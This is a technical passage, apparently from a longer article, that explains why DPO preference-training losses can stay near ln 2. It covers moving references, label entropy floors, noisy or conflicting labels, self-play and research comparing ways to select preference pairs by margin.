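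When each cycle continued from the previous checkpoint, the lucky and bliss scores kept rising in many settings, and in some runs the trait became extreme. The answers mostly stayed coherent according to the judge, although the sentences became much shorter in some runs. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits didn't grow except with a constant learning rate and a large dataset per cycle, and there the score stopped rising after the second cycle.

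In both designs, the reference was the checkpoint that started the cycle. The formula therefore gives a first loss of ln 2 in every cycle, whether the changes accumulate or the model begins afresh.

Against the initial model, the margins in the first design would not start at zero. Let M be the latest checkpoint and M₀ the initial model. The chosen answers are samples from M, so the average of ln(M(y)/M₀(y)) over them is KL(M, M₀), by the definition of the KL divergence. The rejected answers are samples from M₀, so the same average over them is −KL(M₀, M). Subtracting gives

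average Δ against the initial model = KL(M, M₀) + KL(M₀, M)

for answers sampled at the models' normal probabilities. Both terms are positive whenever the two models differ. The new pairs therefore agree, on average, with changes that M has already made, and their average margin would be positive from the start if M₀ were still the reference. With M as the reference, the same pairs start at zero margin and push the model further in the same direction.

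### Margins against one fixed model

Developers can see the accumulated change by letting the training reference move but evaluating against one fixed reference model. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, which studies what happens to earlier preferences when a model learns new ones. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO in two stages, each on a different kind of preference. The second stage used the model from the end of the first as its reference, but all the evaluations used the original model as the reference.

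In one experiment, the first stage taught harmlessness and the second helpfulness, both with Anthropic's data. The table gives average margins on held-out pairs.

| Evaluation pairs | After stage 1, against the original | After stage 2, against the original | Change during stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.925 | 0.707 | −0.218 |
| Helpfulness | −0.508 | 0.283 | +0.791 |

The last column is also the final model's margin against the stage 2 reference, because the change in the policy's log-probability gap since the original model is the change during stage 1 plus the change since then.

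At the start of stage 2, both groups of pairs would have had zero margins against the new reference and a loss of exactly ln 2. Measured against the original model, though, the policy had already learned much of the harmlessness preference and had moved the wrong way on helpfulness. A validation log that used the stage 2 reference would show a helpfulness margin of 0.791 from the second stage, but 0.508 of this only made up for what the first stage had lost.

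How the first stage's margin changes during later training depends on the order of the stages and the kind of preference. When helpfulness came first, its margin fell from 0.731 to 0.228 during harmlessness training. With another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness margin was 14.1 after the first stage and rose to 16.9 during helpfulness training.

This check takes little compute, because the original model's log-probabilities for a fixed set of evaluation pairs can be computed once and stored. Each evaluation then needs only the current policy's log-probabilities. If β differs between rounds, it is best to record Δ itself, because margins calculated with different β can't simply be added.

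Bhandari and colleagues count ties as half a win, so the original, unchanged model has an accuracy of 50%, whereas in TRL the same model would have 0%.

### Image models with near-chance accuracy

DPO also works for diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The probability of a finished image is impractical to compute for these models, so Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the image and measures how well the policy and the reference predict that noise. The implicit reward is the reference's squared error minus the policy's. When the two models are identical, all the rewards are zero and the loss is ln 2, as with text.

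In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested a released Diffusion-DPO checkpoint based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On 5,000 validation pairs, the preferred image had the higher implicit reward only 48.26% of the time, slightly less often than chance. But when the checkpoint and the base model generated images from the same prompts, five automatic scorers preferred the checkpoint's image in 67.1% of cases on average, with individual scorers ranging from 56.9% to 77.8%. Training had clearly changed what the model generates, although the implicit rewards on existing images did not predict people's choices.

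We can't conclude that the loss stayed at ln 2, because Kang and colleagues don't report the preference loss over training, and accuracy depends only on the signs of the margins. Accuracy near one half could come from tiny margins, or from large margins that are positive and negative about equally often, which can put the loss well above ln 2. The method used a β of 5,000, so even very small differences in prediction error could have produced large margins.

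Among the other models in the study, this accuracy is only loosely connected to image quality. A model fine-tuned only on the preferred images, without a preference loss, had an accuracy of 50.7%, and the scorers preferred its images to the base model's in 76.8% of cases. The study's proposed method had an accuracy of 60.1%, and the scorers preferred its images in 78.8% of cases.

Their method also moves the reference. Copying the policy into the reference every 32 steps, with no other restriction, damaged the model until it could no longer produce plausible images. TR-DPO had worked well with the same interval on the language model Llama 3, so an interval that is safe for one model can harm another. Kang and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of the reference as an anchor, since staying close to a reference that generates poor images no longer protects the policy.

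They estimate how far the reference has drifted from the original model and stop updating it once the drift passes a limit. With this limit as the only change to Diffusion-DPO, the average preference rate rose to 76.8%, from 69.4% in their own baseline run. The full method, which also gives more weight to part of the denoising process, reached 78.8% with the limit at 0.005, 74.8% with a limit five times tighter, and 71.5% with one five times looser.

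## Preference labels that cancel out

Labels can also keep the loss at ln 2. If raters are equally likely to choose either of two answers, the average loss is lowest when the margin is zero, however well the training works.

### The lowest loss that labels allow

Suppose a randomly chosen rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability p. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference training usually assumes labels of this kind, each a random draw from the whole population of raters. If the policy's margin for A over B is m, the expected loss is

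−p ln σ(m) − (1 − p) ln σ(−m)

The optimum given earlier corresponds to m = ln(p/(1 − p)), and substituting this margin gives

lowest expected loss = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is the entropy of the label, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

| p | Best margin | Lowest average loss | Distance below ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
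| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.562 | 0.131 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

The best possible loss on fresh pairs is ln 2 only if the labels are random, but it is just slightly lower when labels agree weakly. If each label has a 60% chance of favoring the more commonly preferred response (p = 0.6), even a perfect policy lowers the loss by just 0.020. Its reward accuracy would be 60%, which is easier to notice in a log.

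The floor for a dataset is the average of its pairs' entropies. If half the pairs have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.9, the floor is 0.509, compared with 0.611 if every pair has p = 0.7.

Agreement between raters gives a rough estimate of the floor. Two independent raters agree on a pair with probability p² + (1 − p)². *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that raters comparing summaries agreed 66.9% of the time. If p were the same for every pair, it would be 0.79 and the floor would be 0.513. If raters were instead unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, about two thirds of the pairs would be random and the floor would be 0.459. Any other mixture with the same agreement rate has a floor between these two values, so disagreement of this size can't explain a loss of ln 2 (about 0.693).

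Noisy labels also slow the start of training. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the average gradient at zero margin shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. The average logged margin shrinks by the same factor again, because learning the correct preference makes the margin negative on pairs with wrong labels. Under SGD, the loss therefore initially falls (1 − 2ε)² times as fast as with correct labels, or 1/25 as fast when ε = 0.4.

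The policy can still learn the right preference from such labels. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that when labels are flipped at random with probability one half, the expected error on held-out pairs is exactly one half. At lower flip rates, the error can stay close to zero if the two kinds of prompt are well separated and there are enough pairs. The required gap between the flip rate and one half shrinks roughly as √(ln N/N), where N is the number of pairs, so going from 100 to 10,000 pairs makes it about seven times smaller. The proof covers one-token answers and short training runs. In that setting, a policy can order nearly all pairs correctly by the true labels while its loss on the noisy labels stays above the entropy of those labels.

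### Memorising random labels

The floor applies to labels the policy hasn't seen. In most datasets each pair has a single fixed label, which the policy can memorise even if it came from a coin flip. As before, let d be the gradient of a pair's Δ with respect to the weights. If no pair's d is a linear combination of the others, some change to the weights raises all the margins at once, whichever answers the coin flips marked as chosen. Such a change usually exists when a network has millions of trainable weights and is trained on a few thousand pairs.

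In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019), image classifiers also reached 100% training accuracy on pictures with random labels. Classifiers trained from different random starts ended up similar to each other when the labels were true, but not when they were random.

During the first pass over a dataset, each batch is new to the policy, so the training loss behaves like a held-out loss. With coin-flip labels, it stays at ln 2 or slightly above. From the second pass on, the training loss can fall towards zero as the policy memorises the training pairs. The held-out loss can only rise from ln 2. The labels are unrelated to the margins, so the identity given earlier reduces to ln 2 plus the spread term. For example, if memorisation pushes the held-out margins to +2 or −2, the held-out loss is 1.13.

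Real preference data shows a milder version of this pattern. In the Pythia run by Chen and colleagues, the training loss kept falling after the model began to overfit. The technical report *Command A* (2025) says that reward model performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data, so the developers limited the first stage to a single pass over about 4 million examples.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured memorisation of individual preference pairs. They trained 1-billion-parameter reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two human preference datasets. For every pair, they compared the predictions of models that had seen it with those of models that had not. Models predicted most pairs better after training on them, but large differences were rare because models also predicted most pairs well without having seen them. If the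 labels had been coin flips, predictions on unseen pairs would have been right only half the time on average.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness data and deliberately swapped some of the labels. They trained for three rounds, each a single pass over 12,000 pairs at β = 0.1. The table shows how often, in percent, a judge model preferred answers from the model trained with ordinary iterative DPO to those from the starting model.

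| Share of labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 0.3 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 0.7 | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

Swapping half the labels makes them random, and the result stayed within about a point of the 50% that an unchanged model would get. The gap between chosen and rejected rewards also shrank. At a swap rate of 0.7, the model got worse. The lowest possible loss in the first round is the same at 0.3 and 0.7, since reversing every label only changes the sign of the best margin. So a falling loss shows that the labels are consistent, but they may still be wrong.

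### Opposite labels on the same pair

When a dataset contains the same two answers twice, with A chosen once and B chosen once, the policy can't memorise both labels. If m is the margin for A over B and d is the gradient of Δ in that direction, the two gradients of the loss are

−β σ(−m) d and +β σ(m) d

and their sum is β(2σ(m) − 1)d. At zero margin this is exactly zero. At m = 1 and β = 0.1 the sum is +0.046d, and since training moves the weights against the gradient, the margin shrinks. Opposing labels in equal numbers therefore pull the margin back to zero whenever it moves away.

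At zero margin, two copies of a pair with opposite labels contribute nothing to the gradient norm if they are in the same batch. If they are in different batches, each copy gives a normal gradient, and the updates push the policy in opposite directions. With 60 labels for A and 40 for B, the average gradient at zero margin is a fifth of what it would be if all 100 agreed.

More often, the conflict is between different pairs. Suppose half the raters prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, with each rater labelling different prompts. The part of d that concerns length cancels across the dataset, but the parts specific to each pair remain, and the policy can memorise them. It may also learn some other feature that happens to fit the labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach the models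 superficial cues such as text format.

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) studied conflicting preferences within a country. They took survey questions about global issues and had GPT-3.5 write a conversational answer for each possible opinion. For each pair, they drew the chosen opinion according to the country's survey results and the rejected one at random from the rest. They built datasets for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, then trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B with DPO at β = 0.1 for 20 epochs. The margins rose on test pairs where the chosen answer expressed the most common opinion, but stayed negative and kept falling on pairs where it expressed the least common one.

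Yao and colleagues explain this by saying that the loss terms of opposite labels can cancel out. Strictly speaking, only the gradients can cancel, since both losses are positive and add up to at least 2 ln 2. In this experiment the gradients didn't cancel at zero either, because the groups were unequal. On one question, about the European Union's response to climate change, 56% of respondents chose "somewhat good job" and 8% chose "very bad job", so the first opinion would beat the second seven times as often as it lost. The margin that minimizes the average loss is ln 7, or 1.95, for the majority label and −1.95 for the minority label. Successful DPO training on such data therefore produces negative margins for minority labels.

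The same formula explains why DPO also made the models less representative. Supervised training had already brought the reference model close to the survey results. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1.95 means a Δ of 19.5, so the ideal policy would multiply the reference model's odds of one opinion over the other by 7¹⁰, or about 280 million. For the United States, DPO increased the distance between the model's opinions and the survey (0 means identical) from 0.261 to 0.385 for GPT-2 Large and from 0.122 to 0.352 for Pythia.

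The paper's alternative, GDPO (Group Distributional Preference Optimization), trains the model to state an opinion first, with probabilities matched to the survey, and then to prefer answers that fit that opinion. The stated opinion becomes part of the context, so opposite labels no longer apply to the same comparison. Margins rose for both groups, and the distances fell to 0.188 and 0.068.

### Disagreement that a margin cannot describe

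A margin of zero is also the correct result for a pair that splits the raters evenly, whether they hardly care or feel strongly. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that the Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin, even when it is trained on the full vote shares. Their reward model gives each answer an average reward and a variance. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by ten leaves every preference probability unchanged. Their method fixes the scale by adding two rough quality labels per answer. It produced better reward models than the baselines on four datasets with split votes.

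*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes rater error, which clearer instructions can reduce, from differences in belief, which it recommends recording and analysing. Raters also contradict themselves. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median rater in PRISM, one of the datasets that Verhoeven and colleagues used, gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar prompts they had rated. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the share was about a third. Similar prompts can deserve different scores, though, so these figures don't show that the labels were random.

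Several variants of DPO try to correct wrong labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) argues that existing methods focus on whether a label is correct or flipped and give less attention to pairs with no preference. There is nothing to correct on a pair with p = 0.5, because neither label is wrong.

### Self-play that ends at ln 2

In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a loss of ln 2 is the goal. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses human-written answers as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected. The loss has the same form as in DPO, with the latest model as the reference. After each round, the new model writes new rejected answers.

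Suppose the model now writes exactly as the humans do, so that both answers come from the same distribution. Any two answers are then equally likely to appear in either order, and the average loss is the average of

½(−ln σ(m) − ln σ(−m))

which is at least ln 2 because the loss curve is convex. The current model already achieves ln 2, so no other policy can do better. Before that point, the lowest possible loss is ln 2 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, between the ordered pairs and the same pairs with their answers swapped.

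For example, suppose humans answer "yes" 60% of the time and "no" otherwise. If the model says "yes" 40% of the time, the lowest possible loss is 0.654. At 50% it is 0.683, and at 60% it is 0.693. The lowest possible loss rises from round to round as the model improves.

The published results are consistent with this. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, four rounds of SPIN raised the average score on six benchmarks by 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points. Gains can shrink for other reasons, so the decline doesn't prove that the distributions had become equal. DPO on 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs then added 0.89 points, which shows that the model could still learn from a different source of preferences.

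*SPACE* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) found that SPIN's average score fell after peaking at iteration 2. It explains that the loss becomes constant when the generated answer equals the human one, so any policy is optimal and training becomes unstable. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) gives the same explanation. This explanation is correct if the two texts in each pair are identical. If they are different texts from the same distribution, moving the margins raises the expected loss. With a finite dataset, the policy can still memorise which answer in each pair a human wrote, and that could also make later rounds worse.

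Both methods change the loss so that the model still has something to learn. SPACE classifies each answer separately as human or generated, and the later method adds a comparison between the current model's answers and those of the initial model.

### Telling cancelled labels from a policy that is not moving

Collecting second labels is the most direct test. If raters prefer the first answer in a pair with probability p, two independent raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half and equals it only at p = 0.5. Average agreement is therefore 50% only if every pair is a coin flip. With 400 relabelled pairs, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so 67% agreement would clearly rule out coin flips on every pair. Searching the dataset for the same two answers ranked in both orders is an even cheaper test because it needs no new labels.

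A separate reward model can stand in for the second rater. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that such a model agreed with the label on only 70–80% of pairs in four popular DPO datasets. If the labels were random, a model that hadn't seen them would agree about half the time. A model that predicts 70% of fresh labels correctly can reach a loss of 0.611 by giving its choice a margin of 0.85 on every pair, so the lowest achievable loss can't be higher than that. The study's reward model was trained on a mixture of preference datasets, and any overlap with these four may have inflated the agreement.

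If the dataset records who labelled each pair, researchers can average the margins separately for each group of raters. Margins of +0.5 for one group and −0.5 for another show that the policy has moved, even though their average is zero. But if two equal groups labelled the same pairs in opposite ways, the margins are near zero for both, as they are for a policy that never moved. Training on only one group's labels, with the same settings, distinguishes these two cases.

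| Test | Coin-flip labels | Two equal groups with opposite tastes | Policy barely moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between any two raters | about 50% | about 50% | can be high |
| Agreement within one group | about 50% | high | can be high |
| Held-out loss after training on one group | ln 2 or above | falls | near ln 2 |
| Training loss on a few distinct pairs, repeated many times | falls | falls | near ln 2 |

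The last row is the earlier test on eight pairs, at the run's own learning rate and with one label per pair.

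## Whether pairs with near-zero margins are worth training on

After a flat run, a developer may want to drop the pairs with near-zero margins and train on the rest. Several studies on selecting preference data seem to support this, but others recommend the opposite. The studies disagree partly because they use "margin" for different quantities.

### Three quantities called a margin

- The external reward gap is the difference between the scores that a rater or a separate reward model gives the two answers. It doesn't involve the policy at all.
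- The implicit margin under another model uses the DPO formula, but with a model that has already been through DPO and that model's own reference. We call this other model the selector.
- The policy's own margin is the one in the training log.

The first two can rank pairs before training, but the third can't, because it starts at zero for every pair. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) points out that this holds however far apart the ratings of the two answers are.

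A pair's implicit margin and its external reward gap often disagree. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) calculated both for four preference datasets and found almost no correlation between them. Many UltraFeedback pairs with a large positive implicit margin had a strongly negative external gap. Implicit margins from a 1-billion and a 3-billion-parameter selector did correlate strongly with each other, but external reward models can disagree. When the paper built pairs to have the largest possible gap under one reward model, a second with a similar benchmark score often gave the two answers similar scores. So whether a pair has a near-zero margin depends on which scorer is used.

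### The case for large margins

Deng and colleagues also used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on pairs from different parts of each ranking, with 2,000 pairs per run. The external scores came from a Skywork reward model, and the selector was a copy of the Llama model trained on 2,000 random pairs. "Near zero" meant a gap between −1 and +1. They calculated the implicit margin without β, so at β = 0.1 this range corresponds to losses between 0.644 and 0.744. The table shows win rates in percent, judged by GPT-4.

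| Training pairs | TL;DR | Anthropic's preferences | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| External gap, most positive | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External gap, near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| External gap, most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
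| Both measures combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on near-zero pairs gave results 3 to 10 points worse than training on random pairs. The most negative pairs, which the scorer ranks opposite to the label, did far worse in most cases. On TL;DR, the near-zero pairs beat both the pairs with the most positive implicit margins and the full dataset. The full dataset is a weak baseline there, since 2,000 random pairs also beat it. All runs made two passes over their data, so the full TL;DR run had about 46 times as many updates as the others and may have overtrained.

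The training loss fell more slowly on near-zero pairs and levelled off at a higher value. But it fell as fast on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, even though training on the most negative pairs produced much worse models. The speed at which the loss falls is therefore a poor guide to how useful a set of pairs is.

Deng and colleagues attribute the advantage of large margins to label noise. Suppose one answer is better by a reward of 1, but the labeller's judgement of the difference is off by +2 or −2, each half the time. The labeller then prefers the better answer with probability σ(3) or σ(−1), which averages 0.61. Fitting a model to these labels gives a reward difference of only 0.45. Selecting pairs with a large observed gap favours those where the error was positive, which raises the estimate. This can correct the underestimate but can also overshoot.

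BeeS combines two margins and ranks a pair low if either is low. It converts each margin into a probability that the label is right, which rises linearly from 0 at a margin of −2 to 1 at an upper limit set from the data. If that limit is 8, a margin of zero becomes a probability of 0.2, although it should be 0.5 because a zero margin favors neither response. If the pair's other margin is 6, that becomes 0.8, and the combined probability is only 0.5. BeeS therefore treats a zero margin as evidence against the label. This works well for picking a few thousand strong pairs, but it doesn't show that the remaining pairs harm training.

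The size of the dataset matters too. A reward difference of 0.1 means that raters choose the better answer 52.5% of the time. Distinguishing that rate from 50% by two standard errors takes about 1,600 independent labels, but only about seven are needed for a reward difference of 2. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tests this by replacing the original scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widens the smallest gaps. Accuracy rises considerably when there are few samples, but the benefit shrinks as the data grows, because the correct order can then be learned even from small gaps.

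There is also a theoretical argument for large margins. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a tighter upper bound on the gradient norm when training favours pairs with both a large true reward gap and a large policy margin, and concludes that such pairs speed up convergence. At the start of a normal run, however, no pair has a large policy margin, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a good model.

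### Keeping or dropping the hardest pairs

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend the opposite of BeeS. They rank pairs by implicit margin under a released 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that has been through DPO, and keep the 10% with the smallest margins. They then trained a different model, the supervised version of Tulu 3 8B, on these pairs. This model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.6% before DPO, and the table gives its win rates after training for four datasets.

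| Dataset | Smallest 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat random ones by about one point each time. Most of the improvement over the starting model came from DPO itself, whichever pairs it used.

The same selection was less successful for training separate reward models. RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Training on the selected 10% gave a better overall score on it than training on the full dataset only for SHP. With the Skywork data, the reward model trained on the selected 10% had 61% accuracy on reasoning questions, compared with 84% for the one trained on the full dataset.

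Qi and colleagues justify their choice with the DPO gradient. Its weight σ(−m) shrinks as the margin m grows, so they expect the model to learn more from pairs with small margins. But they calculate m with the selector, while the weight during training depends on the new policy's margin. A pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05 under the selector, but its weight under the new policy starts at one half, like every other pair's. They also argue that a predicted preference near 50% carries the most information. But if the raters are split, that uncertainty is the entropy floor described earlier, and the model can't learn anything from it.

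In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) drop the hardest pairs instead. Their method, Selective DPO, splits the dataset in half, trains a model on each half and uses it to calculate the loss on the other half. It does this for three splits and measures each pair's difficulty by its average loss. The order in which models learned to rank 300 test pairs was similar across 40 runs with four models, and the average loss predicted this order with rank correlations of about 0.93.

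Gao and colleagues trained on only the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B reached a length-corrected win rate of 27.1%, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO, and Llama 3 8B reached 24.9%, compared with 18.2%. They took the DPO figures from earlier work, but performance also dropped in their own runs once training included difficult pairs. Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers, and the length correction may not fully offset this.

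### Small gaps and wrong orders

The three methods can be compared on UltraFeedback, where each trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Pairs kept | Win rate, selected pairs | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeeS | highest 10% by external and implicit margin | 19.5 | 12.3 | 17.3 |
| Difficulty-based selection | lowest 10% by implicit margin | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
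| Selective DPO | 50% with the lowest held-out loss | 24.9 | – | 18.2 |

The rows show that two nearly opposite choices can match or beat the full dataset. We can't tell from them which method is best, because the starting models and training settings differ.

In Selective DPO, the most difficult pairs are those with the most negative margins, not those with margins near zero. Selective DPO ranks pairs by loss, and for a single model, a higher loss always means a lower margin. A loss of 0.5 means a margin of +0.43, and a loss of 1.0 means −0.54. Qi and colleagues rank by the signed margin rather than its distance from zero, so their selection also starts with the most negative margins.

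So their selection probably contains few near-zero pairs. The Zephyr model from the first section ordered 74% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly. If a selector is as accurate, 26% of pairs have negative margins, and the 10% with the lowest margins are all in the wrong order. That 10% would include near-zero pairs only if the selector ordered nearly 90% correctly. At 74% accuracy, near-zero pairs would be about three quarters of the way from easiest to hardest, so Selective DPO would drop them when keeping 50% of the data but not when keeping 80%.

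The results on pairs in the wrong order are harder to reconcile. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, the pairs with the most negative implicit margins produced some of the worst models. Qi and colleagues selected pairs from the same end of the ranking and did slightly better than with random pairs. The difference may come from the selectors. The BeeS selector was trained on the same dataset, so a strongly negative margin suggests that a label conflicts with the others. A model trained on other preferences may give a correctly labeled pair a negative margin because of length or style. Neither study tested the other's selector, so this explanation is a guess.

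One result suggests that the most negative pairs are harmful even with Qi and colleagues' selector. Training on the lowest 5% of SHP gave a RewardBench score of 0.628, compared with 0.706 for the lowest 10% and 0.701 for the full dataset. The lowest 5% still contains about 19,000 pairs, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the lower score.

They also compared their method with Selective DPO, which did worse on all four datasets. But they describe Selective DPO as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which doesn't match the published method. They also used only 10% of the data for it, and Gao and colleagues had warned that keeping only the easiest pairs gives poor results, so this is not a fair test of their rule.

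Gao and colleagues think that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. They sorted a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs by difficulty and found that the best share to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. A pair that is too hard for one model may therefore be useful for a larger one. Margins from different models tend to correlate, but a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking still worked less well for a 7-billion-parameter model than the larger model's own ranking.

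To test whether wrong labels were the cause, the paper swapped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. This didn't help, and the paper concluded that label noise was not the main problem. But the test can only rule out that most of these labels were wrong, so there could still be a lot of noise. If 40% of these labels were wrong, swapping them all would make 60% wrong. If the labels were random, about half would be wrong both before and after the swap.

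### Implicit margins and the quality of a pair

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, object to using implicit margins as a measure of quality at all. They trained a model with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness data and looked at pairs with extreme margins. One pair, about the singer Bessie Smith, had a margin of 88.0 even though the chosen answer was only links and the rejected one told her life story. They consider this close to a swapped label. Another pair had a margin of −43.2 even though the chosen answer was a baguette recipe and the rejected one referred to a guide that it didn't include.

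One could defend the model's ranking in both examples, since the life story is confused and the recipe boils flour and water into a paste and uses no yeast. The table in the section on large margins offers better support for the objection. On TL;DR, the 2,000 pairs with the most positive implicit margins gave a win rate of 30.8%, compared with 46.5% for random pairs.

ε-DPO, proposed by Lee and colleagues, keeps every pair and adjusts β for each one. It uses the policy and reference logits to estimate whether a slightly larger or smaller β would separate the two answers better. On average, the pairs whose β it raises have smaller implicit margins than those whose β it lowers. Raising β increases the gradient, so ε-DPO gives more weight to pairs whose answers the model does not clearly separate. An earlier method, β-DPO, does the opposite and raises β when the margins in a batch are large.

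With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-corrected win rate was 46.4% for ε-DPO, 43.4% for β-DPO and 40.3% for ordinary DPO. But β-DPO sets one β for a whole batch, and its result comes from a separate study, so we can't attribute the difference to the extra weight on confusing pairs.

### Comparisons from 2026

More recent studies suggest that the value of small-gap pairs depends on how the model is trained on them. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure a pair's difficulty by the gap between its two ratings in the dataset, which is below 1 for about half the pairs in UltraFeedback. They drew 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels and trained Llama 3 8B on them with DPO. The smaller the gap, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2.

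They then tried a different loss for the difficult pairs. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, then uses the other 7,387 pairs for ordinary supervised training on the chosen answer. This order improved on DPO alone, and Pang and colleagues report consistent gains over several DPO variants on three benchmarks. Selective DPO was among the methods they compared.

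Supervised training ignores the rejected answer, so this result doesn't show that the preference itself was informative. Two excellent answers can have a rating gap of zero, and a developer who deletes the pair loses good examples to imitate.

Experiments by Tsai and colleagues suggest that the minimum rating gap between paired answers matters little when there are plenty of pairs. In their method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a stronger model rates them together with an answer from a teacher model, and DPO trains on pairs whose ratings differ by at least a set amount. Raising that minimum from 1 to 5 cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, while the length-corrected win rate changed by at most 2.4 points. Nearly 99% of the pairs were therefore unnecessary in this setting, but keeping them did little harm. Each result comes from a single run, and the comparison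 did not include pairs with equal ratings.

In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) use another gap, SimPO's difference in log-probability per token, which can rank pairs because it is generally not zero at the start. They regard near-zero gaps as normal and helpful for stable training, and pairs where the policy strongly prefers the rejected answer as the most disruptive.

Fan and colleagues also show that comparisons between low-gap and high-gap data can depend on the training settings. They trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO, where γ is the target margin. On low-gap data with β = 2, the win rate was 3.2% at γ = 6 but 49.5% at γ = 1. On high-gap data with β = 10, it stayed between 30% and 31.5%. They also cite results from β-DPO in which low-gap data gave 43% and high-gap data 7% at β = 0.1, but 33% and 31% at β = 0.5. If a study tests both kinds of data with one fixed setting, the effect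 of a poor choice of β may therefore look like a difference in data quality.

### Selecting pairs after a flat run

None of these studies supports dropping pairs just because their margins stayed near zero in a flat run. All the margins in that run are small, so ranking pairs by margin may reflect little more than rounding and the random order of the batches. Selecting pairs with the run's final checkpoint has the same problem, since that model has barely moved from its reference. Any model used to select pairs should first reach an accuracy clearly above one half on pairs it hasn't seen.

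Even with a working selector, a near-zero margin on one pair has several possible explanations, and they call for different decisions.

| Explanation | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are identical after truncation | the tokens match | repair the pair or drop it |
| Raters are evenly split | repeated labels go both ways about equally often | expect little from the preference, but consider supervised training |
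| One answer is slightly better | many labels favour the same answer by a small majority | keep it if there are many similar pairs |
| The selector hasn't learned the relevant difference | raters or a suitable reward model see a clear gap | keep it |

The first case is the only one in which DPO is certain to learn nothing from the pair as it stands. In the last case, BeeS would still rank the pair low because one of the two measures it uses is near zero. That is reasonable if training can use only a tenth of the data. Without such a limit, the pair may be worth including, because the new policy could learn something from it that the selector never learned.

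## Whether a plateau shows that more data cannot help

After a flat run, a developer also has to decide whether to collect more preference pairs. It is tempting to read the log like this:

1. The loss stayed at ln 2.
2. So the model learned nothing from these pairs.
3. So these pairs contain no usable signal.
4. So further pairs will not help.

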